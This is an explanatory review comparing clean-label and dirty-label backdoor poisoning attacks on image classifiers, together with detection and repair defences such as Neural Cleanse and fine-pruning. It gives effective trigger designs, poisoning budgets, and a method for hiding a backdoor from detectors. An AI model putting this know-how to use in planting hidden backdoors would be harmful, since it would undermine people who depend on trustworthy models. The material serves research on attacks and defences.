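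None of these comparisons isolates the effect of area, because the triggers also differ in pattern and in the total change they make to the image. Koffas and colleagues varied the size of a square trigger and found that larger squares worked better on CIFAR-10, but the larger squares also changed the image more. A direct test would spread the same total change over increasingly large areas of the image. Barni and colleagues suggested trying local signals on traffic signs but left this to future work.

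## How do the two attacks compare under equal tests, and has the gap closed?

The experiments described so far used different triggers, networks and numbers of images, so it is hard to tell how much an attacker loses by keeping the labels correct. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested six poisoning attacks under the same rules and found that Turner and colleagues' attack almost never worked. All six attacks keep the labels correct, so the benchmark shows how well Turner and colleagues' attack holds up under new conditions but doesn't compare it with a dirty-label attack. Later researchers tested clean-label and dirty-label attacks side by side, and some newer clean-label attacks seem to need no more images than BadNets.

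### From 86% to 1%

Schwarzschild and colleagues first rebuilt each attack in a set-up close to the original. To reproduce Turner and colleagues' attack, they perturbed 500 CIFAR-10 images by up to 16 units per colour value (an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255), added a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the bottom right corner, and trained a narrow residual network from scratch. The attack succeeded in 86% of 100 trials with randomly chosen classes and images.

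The common rules also allowed 500 poisoned images but lowered the bound to 8/255. The victims were three standard convolutional networks, ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11, trained with random flips and crops. Each backdoor attack could use a 5-by-5-pixel patch. The attack succeeded in 2 of 100 trials on VGG11 and in 0 and 1 of 100 on the other two networks, an average of 1%. A network with 94% accuracy puts an image in any particular wrong class about 0.7% of the time, so ordinary errors could explain the result.

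On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 500 training images each, the attack never worked, even with 250 poisoned images. That test had only 25 trials, so the true success rate could be as high as about 11%. Most of the other attacks also did badly against networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, the only one to exceed 3% success was Witches' Brew, which targets a single chosen image and reached 26%.

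Schwarzschild and colleagues also changed the first set-up one part at a time. The table shows the success rate of Turner and colleagues' attack with each change, in per cent.

| Change to the first set-up | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 86 |
| Standard ResNet-18 instead of the narrow network | 80 |
| Bound of 8/255 instead of 16/255 | 10 |
| Flips, crops and rescaled pixel values in training | 1 |
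| Patch of 5 by 5 pixels | 97 |
| Patch of 8 by 8 pixels | 100 |
| Patch with a different picture on it | 2 |

The standard network made no clear difference, because a six-point change is close to the sampling error. The random choice of classes cannot explain the fall to 1%, since the 86% result also came from random classes. Data augmentation alone was enough to defeat the attack. Turner and colleagues had seen the same problem with a trigger in one corner and had solved it by putting the trigger in all four corners. The benchmark allowed only one patch, so it did not test that solution.

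The tighter bound weakened both the perturbation and the trigger. Turner and colleagues limited only the perturbation and added the trigger afterwards, but Schwarzschild and colleagues applied the bound to the finished image, including the trigger. Under the common rules, a pixel that should turn white could become only 8 units brighter, half the amplitude of the faintest trigger in the 2019 version of Turner and colleagues' work. The fall from 86% to 10% could therefore come from the weaker perturbation, the fainter trigger or both.

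The scoring also differs from the usual attack success rate. In each trial, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a network on poisoned data and tested it on one triggered image. The share of trials that succeed estimates the average attack success rate, but it doesn't show how success varies between networks. A score of 86% could mean that 86 of 100 backdoors worked on every image and the other 14 on none, or that all 100 worked on about 86% of images. This ambiguity matters little when the score is close to zero.

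The benchmark is good evidence that the attack fails with one faint patch and ordinary training. It is much weaker evidence that the complete attack fails, because Turner and colleagues' four-corner trigger worked with data augmentation in their own tests.

### Percentages and visible changes

Schwarzschild and colleagues also questioned the habit of stating an attacker's budget as a percentage. They kept the poisoned share at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images. The table shows the success rate (%) of Turner and colleagues' attack at some of these sizes.

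| Training images | Poisoned images | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 4 |
| 30,000 | 300 | 30 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 68 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 92 |

The same percentage of poisoned images thus gave anything from almost no effect to a nearly reliable backdoor. Over the same range, the success rate of Shafahi and colleagues' attack rose from 46% to 78%, while the attack in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* fell from 100% to 26%. The number of poisoned images and the size of the dataset grew together, so the test cannot separate their effects. But it does show that poisoning the same percentage of images does not make two attacks comparable if they were tested on datasets of different sizes.

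To estimate how much of a dataset an attacker could realistically poison, the researchers searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class, so a single website owner would control only a small part of a class collected this way. A clean-label attacker is more limited because they can poison only the target class. With 1,000 equally large classes, a tenth of one class is 0.01% of the dataset.

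Some attacks described as clean-label also produced images that no longer looked clean. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat that Shafahi and colleagues' method made unrecognisable and an aeroplane that another attack covered in heavy noise. Neither example comes from Turner and colleagues' attack, but the 86% result depends on allowing changes of up to 16/255. Turner and colleagues had rejected changes of that size because some of the images seemed to show another class.

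### Both attacks in the same experiment

The clearest side-by-side test is in *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a newer attack. The paper tests BadNets with false labels, the same patch with correct labels, Turner and colleagues' attack and its own attack on three datasets. One of these, PubFig, contains photographs of 83 public figures. The victim was a ResNet-18 trained with augmentation. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, each averaged over three runs.

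| Attack | CIFAR-10, 25 images | PubFig, 3 images | TinyImageNet, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, false labels | 88.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| BadNets patch, correct labels | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Turner and colleagues | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Narcissus | 97.4 | 99.9 | 85.8 |

With 25 CIFAR-10 images, the dirty-label attack usually worked and Turner and colleagues' attack did not. Using so few images is a severe test of their attack, because they had found little benefit with 20 and needed at least 300 for the complete version. Both attacks failed on the other two datasets, so those results don't help measure the gap between them.

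The 88.1% result also makes data augmentation a less likely explanation for the disagreement about how many relabelled images BadNets needs. *The Eminence in Shadow* gives 3,500 for CIFAR-10, but Zeng and colleagues needed only 25 to reach that rate, even though they used flips and crops, which might have made the trigger harder to learn.

Zeng and colleagues then poisoned larger shares of the target class. Both the plain clean-label baseline and Turner and colleagues' attack passed 90% success when the share reached 70%, or 3,500 images. At that share, accuracy on clean images of the target class had dropped from 94% to around 85%, which a user could find by checking each class separately.

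Other researchers have also poisoned a large share of the target class to make Turner and colleagues' attack work. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. It poisoned 50% of the target class in CIFAR-10 and 80% in CIFAR-100, with the trigger in all four corners of the image.

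In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues tested BadNets and Turner and colleagues' attack at five poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10% of the whole training set, or 50 to 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, attack success mostly rose with the rate. At 10%, however, a clean-label attacker has to poison every image in the target class. In the benchmark, networks poisoned by Turner and colleagues' attack had 99% accuracy on a sample of clean training images at the 5% rate and 92% at the 10% rate. Turner and colleagues had seen a similar loss of accuracy after poisoning a whole class.

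Comparing BadNets with Barni and colleagues' stripes shows this loss of clean accuracy more directly. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) used the default settings of *BackdoorBench*, with 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. BadNets reached an attack success rate of 95.0% with a clean accuracy of 91.3%. The stripes reached 98.3%, but clean accuracy was only 84.5%. A network of the same design trained on clean data scores 93.7%, so the stripes lowered accuracy by about nine points, nearly as much as losing one of the ten classes. At this poisoning rate, the clean-label attack would look better in a table that listed only attack success.

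Results for Turner and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 vary too much for a single number to represent them. The table includes two results from Yang and colleagues, who reran the attack to compare it with their checkerboard trigger.

| Test | Poisoned images | Data augmentation | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, 2019 version | 75 | No | Over 50 for half the classes |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, first set-up | 500 | No | 86 |
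| Schwarzschild and colleagues, common rules | 500 | Yes | 1 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 25 | Yes | 3.2 |
| Yang and colleagues, bound of 10/255 | 20 | Yes | 0.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, settings from the original work | 500 | Yes | 23.1 |

Augmentation and the number of images explain much of this variation, but the choice of trigger and bound also matters. Researchers who propose a new attack also have more reason to tune it than to tune an older one. Across the tests, Turner and colleagues' attack is unreliable with a few dozen images, while BadNets can work well with that many.

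### A trigger that resembles the target class

Zeng and colleagues argue that earlier clean-label attacks need many images because their triggers are unrelated to the target class. Their attack, Narcissus, uses a faint pattern that covers the whole image. They compute it to increase a surrogate model's confidence that images of the target class belong to that class, so the pattern acts like an exaggerated feature of the class.

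The Narcissus trigger makes the images easier to classify, whereas Turner and colleagues' approach makes them harder. The network does not have to learn an arbitrary association, because the trigger already resembles a feature that identifies the class.

An attacker using Narcissus also needs less information. Turner and colleagues' perturbations require a surrogate trained on all the classes, but Narcissus needs only examples from the target class and public images from the same general field. For the attack on CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate on TinyImageNet and then briefly on CIFAR-10 birds, the target class. Even without the second step, the attack succeeded 85.9% of the time. Success rates ranged from 82.1% to 100% across nine combinations of surrogate and victim networks.

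The strong CIFAR-10 results came from changing the training images by up to 16 units per colour value, and Zeng and colleagues tripled the trigger's strength to 48 units at test time. The full-strength patches in the BadNets tests could change a value by up to 255, but only in a small area.

A trigger that resembles the target class might fool some networks without any poisoning, which would make it partly an adversarial perturbation. Zeng and colleagues list a 0.44% success rate for a clean CIFAR-10 network but do not say which trigger this is for. Testing the tripled Narcissus trigger on a clean network would show how much of the 97.4% comes from poisoning.

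The more serious doubt is whether Narcissus's results can be reproduced. Yang and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with 20 images and got a success rate of 0.5%, or 1.0% with a somewhat stronger trigger at test time. They used a bound of 10/255 instead of 16/255, targeted aeroplanes instead of birds, and trained for half as many passes, which could explain part of the gap with the published result. But when they used 500 images and Narcissus's published settings, the rate was still only 50.1%, far below what Zeng and colleagues had reported with 25.

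The tighter bound alone is an unlikely explanation, because Zeng and colleagues still reached about 31% with a bound of only 2/255. Yang and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method, so their result is not conclusive. Narcissus reached 97.4% when its inventors tested it, but other attackers may not be able to match that.

### Twenty images with a checkerboard

Yang and colleagues published the Checkerboard attack in May 2026. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and each colour value changed by at most 10 units, it achieved a 95.72% success rate on a ResNet-18, averaged over five runs. Clean accuracy stayed at about 94.6%. The average success rate across all ten target classes was 93.0%, so the result does not depend on one favourable class.

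A network trained without poisoned images assigned 5.2% of the triggered images to the target class, so most of the effect came from poisoning. The trigger had the same strength in training and at test time. Increasing its strength to 15 units at test time raised the success rate to 99.8%.

Yang and colleagues compared several patterns to test whether the theory behind the checkerboard predicts what networks learn. They used 20 images and the same strength for each pattern. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

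| Pattern | Success |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.6 |
| Random light and dark pixels | 4.2 |
| Checkerboard of 2-by-2-pixel blocks | 33.9 |
| Horizontal stripes one pixel wide | 58.4 |
| Vertical stripes one pixel wide | 84.0 |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.7 |

The labels and the number of images did not change, so changing the pattern alone can turn a failed attack into a reliable one. Regular patterns did much better than random ones. The difference between horizontal and vertical stripes is harder to explain, because they are equivalent under the theory when the image is square.

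The checkerboard also has an advantage over a corner patch when the victim uses data augmentation. Flipping a 32-pixel-wide checkerboard or shifting it by one pixel only swaps its light and dark squares, so a checkerboard still covers the image.

Yang and colleagues also poisoned just one CIFAR-10 image and got a success rate of 74.4%, or 95.9% with the stronger trigger at test time. Most earlier clean-label attacks needed hundreds of images. Like all the Checkerboard figures here, this result comes from the attack's inventors. Other researchers could check it easily, since the pattern needs no surrogate model and the poisoned images take less than a tenth of a second to produce.

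With 20 poisoned images, the attack had similar success rates on other convolutional networks, between 89% and 99%. The rates were lower, at 50% and 36%, on two transformers, which process an image mainly by comparing its parts. The attack also needed more images on a harder dataset. On 100 classes of ImageNet, Yang and colleagues raised the bound to 16/255 and reached 83.8% with 520 poisoned images, which made up 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. With 460 images, the rate was 59.2%.

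### What correct labels still cost

BadNets had an 88.1% success rate with 25 images in Zeng and colleagues' test. Checkerboard had a higher success rate with fewer images. But the two attacks differ in their triggers as well as their labels, so this comparison doesn't show how much correct labels alone weaken an attack. To measure that, Zeng and colleagues kept the trigger the same across both kinds of labels. They did this for the BadNets patch, Chen and colleagues' blended picture and a smooth pattern from another attack. The table gives their attack success rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

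| Trigger | Poisoned images | Correct labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 25 | 2.6 | 88.1 |
| Blended picture | 25 | 1.4 | 78.0 |
| Smooth pattern | 400 | 12.7 | 90.1 |

For each of these triggers, keeping the labels correct lowered the success rate by more than 75 percentage points. The old view therefore still holds for an attacker who picks an arbitrary pattern and stamps it on random images, but some attackers can now compensate by choosing a better trigger.

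A better trigger can also help a dirty-label attacker. *The Eminence in Shadow* reports a 99.4% success rate with five relabelled CIFAR-10 images and a trigger computed for the attack. Checkerboard's results with one and 20 correctly labelled images are in the same range, so the best attacks of each kind may now differ little on this dataset. Yang and colleagues compared Checkerboard only with other clean-label attacks. Testing it with false labels would show whether the labels still matter when the trigger is this effective, especially on the ImageNet classes, where it needed to poison a large share of the target class.

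The gap has also narrowed for attackers who can poison several hundred images. In Yang and colleagues' tests with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, five earlier clean-label attacks had success rates above 90%, including Barni and colleagues' stripes (92.5%) and Yu and colleagues' attack (93.1%). The tests used each attack's published settings, so the triggers differed in strength and visibility. The stripes date from 2019, which suggests that part of the apparent gap came from judging clean-label attacks by the corner patch.

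### Physical objects as triggers

An attacker who wants to use a real object as the trigger faces a different problem, because the object's size, angle and lighting vary between photographs. Dao and colleagues presented a clean-label attack for this situation at the AAAI conference in 2026. The attacker adds small perturbations to correctly labelled images of the target class, none of which contain the object, so that training on them has roughly the same effect as training on mislabelled photographs of the object. An employee might use such an attack to make a face-recognition system identify them as the chief executive whenever they wear certain sunglasses.

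Dao and colleagues report that their attack outperformed dirty-label baselines when the backdoor had to work under varied physical conditions. They argue that mislabelled photographs let a network memorise a fixed pattern, which is enough for a digital trigger but not for an object that looks different each time. The comparison is between carefully computed perturbations and ordinary mislabelled photographs, so it does not show that correct labels are themselves an advantage.

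The attacker also has more advantages than in Turner and colleagues' experiments. The attacker knows the design of the pretrained network the victim starts from, and has access to the training data and to photographs of the source class with the object. The backdoor needs to work only on that one class, such as a single employee.

An earlier version of the work, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the results depend on the task. The researchers photographed ten volunteers with various accessories and cats with various objects. They then tried to make a classifier mistake one person for another when sunglasses were present, and a cat for another animal when a tennis ball was present. The table gives the range of percentage success rates across five pairs of classes for the best of their three attack methods.

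| Task | Bound | 5% of target class | 10% of target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, sunglasses | 8/255 | 0 to 97 | 0 to 98 |
| Faces, sunglasses | 16/255 | 85 to 99 | 98 to 100 |
| Animals, tennis ball | 8/255 | 2 to 8 | 7 to 30 |
| Animals, tennis ball | 16/255 | 5 to 13 | 10 to 36 |

Each volunteer had about 330 clean photographs on average, so 10% of a class is only about 33 images. With the larger bound, poisoning that many was enough for the attack to succeed on every pair of faces. The attack usually failed on animals, probably because sunglasses hide the eyes, while a tennis ball leaves the cat fully recognisable.

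Dao and colleagues also tried the physical equivalent of the plain clean-label baseline, adding correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing the sunglasses. This had no effect for four of the five pairs. For the fifth, the attack succeeded 81.5% of the time when the added photographs made up 10% of the class, but the sunglasses already caused the desired mistake 26.2% of the time without poisoning. They suspect that the target person's own glasses resembled the trigger.

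All these results come from the inventors' own photographs and tests. Zeng and colleagues had earlier reported a physical version of Narcissus that used a conspicuous printed patch, but Dao and colleagues found its description not detailed enough to judge how well it would work in practice. Their own attack can be set off by accident by other objects or by other people wearing the trigger, and an innocent user misidentified as the chief executive may report the fault.

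## Do defences that catch one attack catch the other?

Some defences catch both attacks, but many catch only one. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) compared ways of detecting backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, identified 90% of the BadNets backdoors and none of those planted with Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. Another detector found the clean-label backdoors more often than the BadNets ones. Defenders can look for poisoned images in the training data, look for a backdoor in the trained network, or try to repair the network whether or not they have found one.

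### Unusual images within a class

Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Mądry published a method called spectral signatures in 2018. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records each image's features, the numbers that reach the last layer. For the $n$ images with a given label, let $h_i$ be the features of image $i$ and $\bar h$ their average. The covariance matrix describes how the features vary together:

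$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^{\top}$$

The defender finds the direction $v$ in which the features vary most. This is the top eigenvector of $\Sigma$, or equivalently the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are $h_i-\bar h$. Each image's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

$$s_i = \big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender then removes the highest-scoring images, usually 1.5 times as many as the attacker could plausibly have added, and trains a new network on the rest.

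The method works if the poisoned images form a separate group. Let $\rho$ be their share of the images with that label, and $D$ the distance between the average features of the poisoned and clean images. The gap between the groups adds $\rho(1-\rho)D^2$ to the variance along the line joining their averages. Suppose the features otherwise have a standard deviation of at most one in any direction. With 75 relabelled images among 5,000 genuine aeroplanes, the added variance exceeds one only if $D$ is more than about 8.3. With 300 correctly labelled poisoned images in a class of 5,000, a $D$ of 4.2 is enough. Judged only by the number of poisoned images, the clean-label attack is therefore easier to find, because it needs more of them.

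The distance between poisoned and clean images is probably smaller in a clean-label attack, which helps the attacker. A cat relabelled "aeroplane" differs from real aeroplanes in both content and trigger, while a stamped aeroplane differs only in its trigger. Turner and colleagues' perturbation adds back some of the difference, because the network cannot recognise the altered aeroplane without the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that such images can be distinctive, but they trained 100,000 networks per attack to tell them apart.

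In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues tested spectral signatures and several other filters against 12 attacks, including these two. In most cases, the attacks succeeded more often as the poisoning rate rose, probably because the filters missed more poisoned images. An imperfect filter may still protect better against a clean-label attack than a dirty-label one. If it removes 90% of 500 poisoned images, 50 remain. Yang, Miller and Kesidis found that 50 relabelled images were enough for a 99.9% attack success rate, whereas Turner and colleagues' complete attack needed at least 300 images.

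Counting the images in each class is a much simpler check, but it can only work against false labels. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, point out that if an attacker relabels 20% of a ten-class dataset, the target class grows to about 28% of the data. Counting labels is then enough to identify the target. With 50 relabelled images, the target class would grow only from 5,000 images to about 5,050, and Turner and colleagues' attack does not change the class counts.

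Anti-backdoor learning assumes that poisoned images are easier to learn than clean ones, so the defender sets aside the images with the lowest loss early in training and later trains the network to forget them. Wu and colleagues tested this defence against Turner and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10. With 2,500 poisoned images, none of the 500 images that the method set aside was poisoned, although a random selection would have included about 25. This is probably because Turner and colleagues deliberately made their poisoned images hard to learn, so the loss on them stays high at first.

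When the attacker poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class, all 500 images that the defence set aside were poisoned. By then, the network could recognise the class from the trigger alone. The assumption that networks learn poisoned images faster than clean ones does not always hold for BadNets either, because its small patch can take longer to learn.

### A shortcut into one class

A buyer who receives only a trained network cannot inspect the training data. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang, Yuanshun Yao and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs only the network and some clean images. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that the trigger provides a shortcut from the other classes to the target class.

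For each class $t$, the defender searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that turn images from the other classes into $t$:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,\; t\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The original pixel stays unchanged where the mask is 0, and the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1. The first term is small when the network assigns the altered images to $t$. The second term is $\lambda$ times the sum of the mask values, so it favours small patterns.

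The defender then compares the mask sizes. In an ordinary network, turning every image into an aeroplane should take a fairly large change, while a network with a three-by-three-pixel backdoor may need only a few pixels. Let $a_t$ be the mask size for class $t$, $M$ the median over all classes and MAD the median distance from $M$. The outlier score is

$$0.6745\,\frac{M-a_t}{\text{MAD}}$$

A score above 2 counts as evidence of a backdoor. Suppose ten classes have mask sizes of 9, 40, 42, 45, 46, 48, 50, 52, 55 and 58. The median is 47 and the MAD is 5, so the first class scores 5.1 and the defender flags it. If its mask size were 40, it would score only 0.9.

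This argument does not depend on false labels. A clean-label backdoor that works on images from every other class is also a shortcut, so Neural Cleanse should in principle find it. That makes the 0% result harder to explain than a failure to find mislabelled images would be. A trigger that occupies all four corners may need a larger mask, which would make the target class less of an outlier. The search may also converge on a different pattern. The comparison does not test either explanation.

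Arazzi and Nocera examined the masks for Narcissus, Zeng and colleagues' clean-label attack with a trigger that resembles the target class. On CIFAR-10, every class had a mask of about 30 to 50 pixels out of 1,024, and each of these patterns worked on about 96% of images. The true target's mask was only the sixth-smallest on a ResNet-18 and the ninth-smallest on a VGG-19, so on both networks the smallest mask belonged to a class the attacker had not chosen.

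### Looking away from a class's own features

Some classes are naturally easy to reach, which can cause a false alarm on a clean network or hide the real target of a backdoored one. Yang, Miller and Kesidis try to avoid both problems by steering the search away from features that belong to the class itself. Their method, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), can be added to several existing detectors.

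It worked best with MM-BD, a detector that looks for an input on which one class's score exceeds all the others by as much as possible. An unusually large margin suggests a backdoor. With CSO, the defender searches for the input $z$ that maximises

$$g_t(z)-\max_{k\ne t}g_k(z)-\lambda\,C_t(z)$$

Here $g_k(z)$ is the score of class $k$. The penalty $C_t(z)$ is the average similarity between the features of $z$ and those of clean images from class $t$, ignoring negative values. The defender uses ten clean images per class to identify that class's features.

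A linear classifier shows why this could help. Suppose the weights for each class are a weighted sum of its training images. If the defender searches only among inputs at right angles to all the clean images of a class, every such input scores zero for an unpoisoned class. Some can score above zero for the target class, because its weights also include poisoned images, which contain something the clean ones lack.

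Yang, Miller and Kesidis justify that last step on the grounds that the poisoned images come from another class, which is true only of dirty-label attacks. A cat relabelled as an aeroplane contributes both cat features and the trigger to what remains, whereas a correctly labelled aeroplane contributes the trigger and any perturbation. The argument therefore still holds for clean-label attacks if the trigger and perturbation differ from ordinary aeroplane features.

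They apparently do for Turner and colleagues' attack. Yang, Miller and Kesidis measured how similar triggered images of other classes were to clean images of the target class, using only the features important to that class. For Turner and colleagues' attack, the similarity at the last convolutional layer was 0.22, compared with 0.77 among the clean target images. For BadNets, the figures were 0.32 and 0.56. Images with Turner and colleagues' trigger were therefore no more like the target class than images with the BadNets trigger.

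Yang, Miller and Kesidis poisoned only enough images for an attack success rate of about 90%, to make detection difficult. On CIFAR-10, this took 50 images for BadNets and 2,500 for Turner and colleagues' attack, which succeeded 88.5% of the time. They trained ten networks per attack and scanned each one five times. They counted a detection only if the detector also identified the right target class. The table includes UNICORN, which searches for a wider variety of triggers than Neural Cleanse does. All figures in the table are percentages.

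| Dataset | Detector | False alarms on clean networks | BadNets backdoors identified | Turner and colleagues' backdoors identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | 28 | 90 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | UNICORN | 48 | 54 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10 | MM-BD | 14 | 82 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MM-BD with CSO | 4 | 92 | 76 |
| Traffic signs | Neural Cleanse | 38 | 72 | 42 |
| Traffic signs | UNICORN | 54 | 12 | 22 |
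| Traffic signs | MM-BD | 24 | 52 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | MM-BD with CSO | 14 | 78 | 100 |

On CIFAR-10, three of the four detectors had more trouble finding the clean-label backdoor than the dirty-label one, even though it used 50 times as many poisoned images. CSO reduced MM-BD's gap between the two attacks from 52 percentage points to 16 and lowered its false-alarm rate. It hardly helped Neural Cleanse, which still identified only 4% of the clean-label backdoors. UNICORN's 74% detection rate is less impressive because it also raised false alarms on almost half of the clean networks.

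The traffic-sign results mostly reverse the order, but they are a poor guide to a realistic attack. Turner and colleagues' attack lowered clean accuracy on this dataset from about 95% to 84%, a drop that an ordinary accuracy test would probably reveal. The two attacks also used different network designs on this dataset. On both datasets, each figure comes from only ten networks, so differences of 10 or 20 points could be due to chance.

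Detection rates also vary greatly among clean-label attacks. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD identified every backdoor planted with Barni and colleagues' stripes, with or without CSO, but only 16% of the Narcissus backdoors on its own and 56% with CSO. This makes sense because the Narcissus trigger imitates the target class, so a search that avoids the features of the class also avoids part of the trigger. MM-BD's success may depend more on how the network represents the trigger than on whether the labels were correct.

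Correctly labelled images that carry the trigger can also help hide a dirty-label backdoor. Yang, Miller and Kesidis added the trigger to 50 images from one source class and relabelled them, then added it to 50 images from other classes without changing their labels. The second group trained the network to ignore the trigger on those classes, which weakened the shortcut from them to the target class. Neural Cleanse's detection rate fell from 94% to 48%, and the rate for MM-BD with CSO fell from 96% to 70%. With 150 correctly labelled images, the rate for MM-BD with CSO fell to 46%, while the attack still succeeded 89% of the time.

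### Measuring how hard a class is to relearn

Arazzi and Nocera looked for the backdoor in the network's weights. For each class, they trained a low-rank adapter, which is a small set of additional weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. They expected the target class of a backdoor to need only a small adjustment, in a direction that the original weights already support. For each class $c$, they computed

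$$P_c = z_C(c) - z_E(c)$$

$z_C$ measures how well the adapter lines up with the original weights, and $z_E$ measures the adapter's size relative to those weights. Both are expressed relative to the other classes. The class with the highest $P_c$ is the suspected target. They calculated $P_c$ twice, once with clean images of the class and once with images generated from the network. They named one class if the two results agreed and drew up a shortlist if not.

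Across four datasets and three dirty-label attacks, the method ranked the true target first 86.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for MM-BD and 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. But the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training set, which is 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. When the rate on CIFAR-10 was cut to 1%, the suspects included the true target for 42% of networks, down from 96%. Even 1% is 500 images, several times what a BadNets attacker needs.

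Narcissus was even harder to detect. On three of four CIFAR-10 architectures, neither calculation ranked the true target first. Neural Cleanse missed the target on both networks it was tested on, and another detector, K-Arm, missed it on all four. MM-BD found it on one of the four.

The adapter for the Narcissus target class aligned unusually badly with the original weights, whereas a dirty-label backdoor makes the target's adapter align unusually well. Arazzi and Nocera tried treating any unusual alignment, good or bad, as suspicious. The Narcissus target then always ranked among the top three classes, but the rate at which the BadNets target ranked first fell from 86% to 29%. Clean networks also looked more suspicious than backdoored ones.

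The method also raised a false alarm on 25% of the 48 clean networks tested. The rate was 41.7% for datasets with ten classes and 8.3% for those with more. Two calculations are more likely to agree by chance when there are fewer classes.

### Pruning and retraining

A defender can try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger, as in fine-pruning, a 2018 method by Kang Liu and two BadNets co-authors, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. The defender runs clean images through the network and records how active each neuron in the last convolutional layer is. The defender then removes the least active neurons one at a time until accuracy on clean images begins to fall. The remaining network is then fine-tuned, or trained a little further, on clean images.

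Pruning assumes that clean and triggered images activate different neurons. Gu and colleagues found this separation in their traffic-sign networks, so the assumption suits BadNets well. The assumption does not depend on false labels, because a clean-label backdoor must also detect the trigger. It is more doubtful if the trigger resembles the target class, since removing the neurons that respond to the trigger may damage ordinary recognition.

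Wu and colleagues found that most defences removed BadNets easily. They combined the two effects of a defence into one score:

$$\frac{\text{fall in attack success}-\text{fall in clean accuracy}+1}{2}$$

They count a rise in attack success or clean accuracy as a fall of zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% while lowering clean accuracy by two points scores 0.94. Readers need the attack's original success rate to interpret the score, because even a perfect defence can score no more than 0.8 against an attack that works only 60% of the time without it.

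They examined fine-tuning more closely for Turner and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, giving the defender 2,500 clean images. Fine-tuning hardly changed the neurons' response to poisoned images when the attacker had poisoned 2,500 images, but it changed that response much more and greatly weakened the backdoor when the attacker had poisoned 5,000.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the effect of fine-tuning depends on how well the network already classifies the images used for it. At the lower poisoning rate, the network classified nearly all of these images correctly, so the loss was small and training changed the weights little. At the higher rate, it made more mistakes because the attacker had poisoned the whole target class. Plain fine-tuning thus worked best against the version of the attack that was already easiest to notice, which a careful attacker would avoid.

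With fine-pruning and two other methods that end with fine-tuning, the attack success rate after repair first rose and then dropped sharply as the poisoning rate increased. This pattern was similar across attacks. A defence that passes a test at a 10% poisoning rate can therefore fail at a lower one.

### What a repair costs

Arazzi and Nocera compared several repairs on networks with dirty-label backdoors. Their own repair reconstructs a trigger for the suspected class, stamps it on clean images, and trains an adapter to give these images their correct labels. If the reconstruction covers a large, diffuse area, they fine-tune on clean images instead.

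The comparison included three other defences. Adversarial neuron pruning removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. Neural attention distillation retrains the network to match the inner-layer responses of a cleaner one. I-BAU searches for perturbations that fool the network and trains it to resist them. The table gives averages in per cent.

| Repair | Attack success afterwards | Clean accuracy afterwards |
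|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 32.6 | 72.6 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 32.2 | 76.9 |
| Neural attention distillation | 12.7 | 64.5 |
| I-BAU | 8.3 | 54.6 |
| Arazzi and Nocera | 19.9 | 78.2 |

The repairs that removed most of the backdoor also did the most damage to clean accuracy. The averages are only roughly comparable, because neural attention distillation and I-BAU ran on just two of the four network designs. Results also varied a lot around the averages. After fine-pruning, the attack success rate had a mean of 32.6% but a median of 12.8%, so a minority of failures accounts for much of the mean.

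Repairing every network as a precaution lowers accuracy even when there is no backdoor. On clean CIFAR-10 networks, neural attention distillation and I-BAU lowered accuracy by 20 to 31 points on average. Arazzi and Nocera's method repaired only the networks it had wrongly flagged as backdoored, and these lost 2.7 points on average.

For Narcissus, the repair worked well once the defender knew the target class. Before the repair, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time on all four CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the results in per cent.

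| Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
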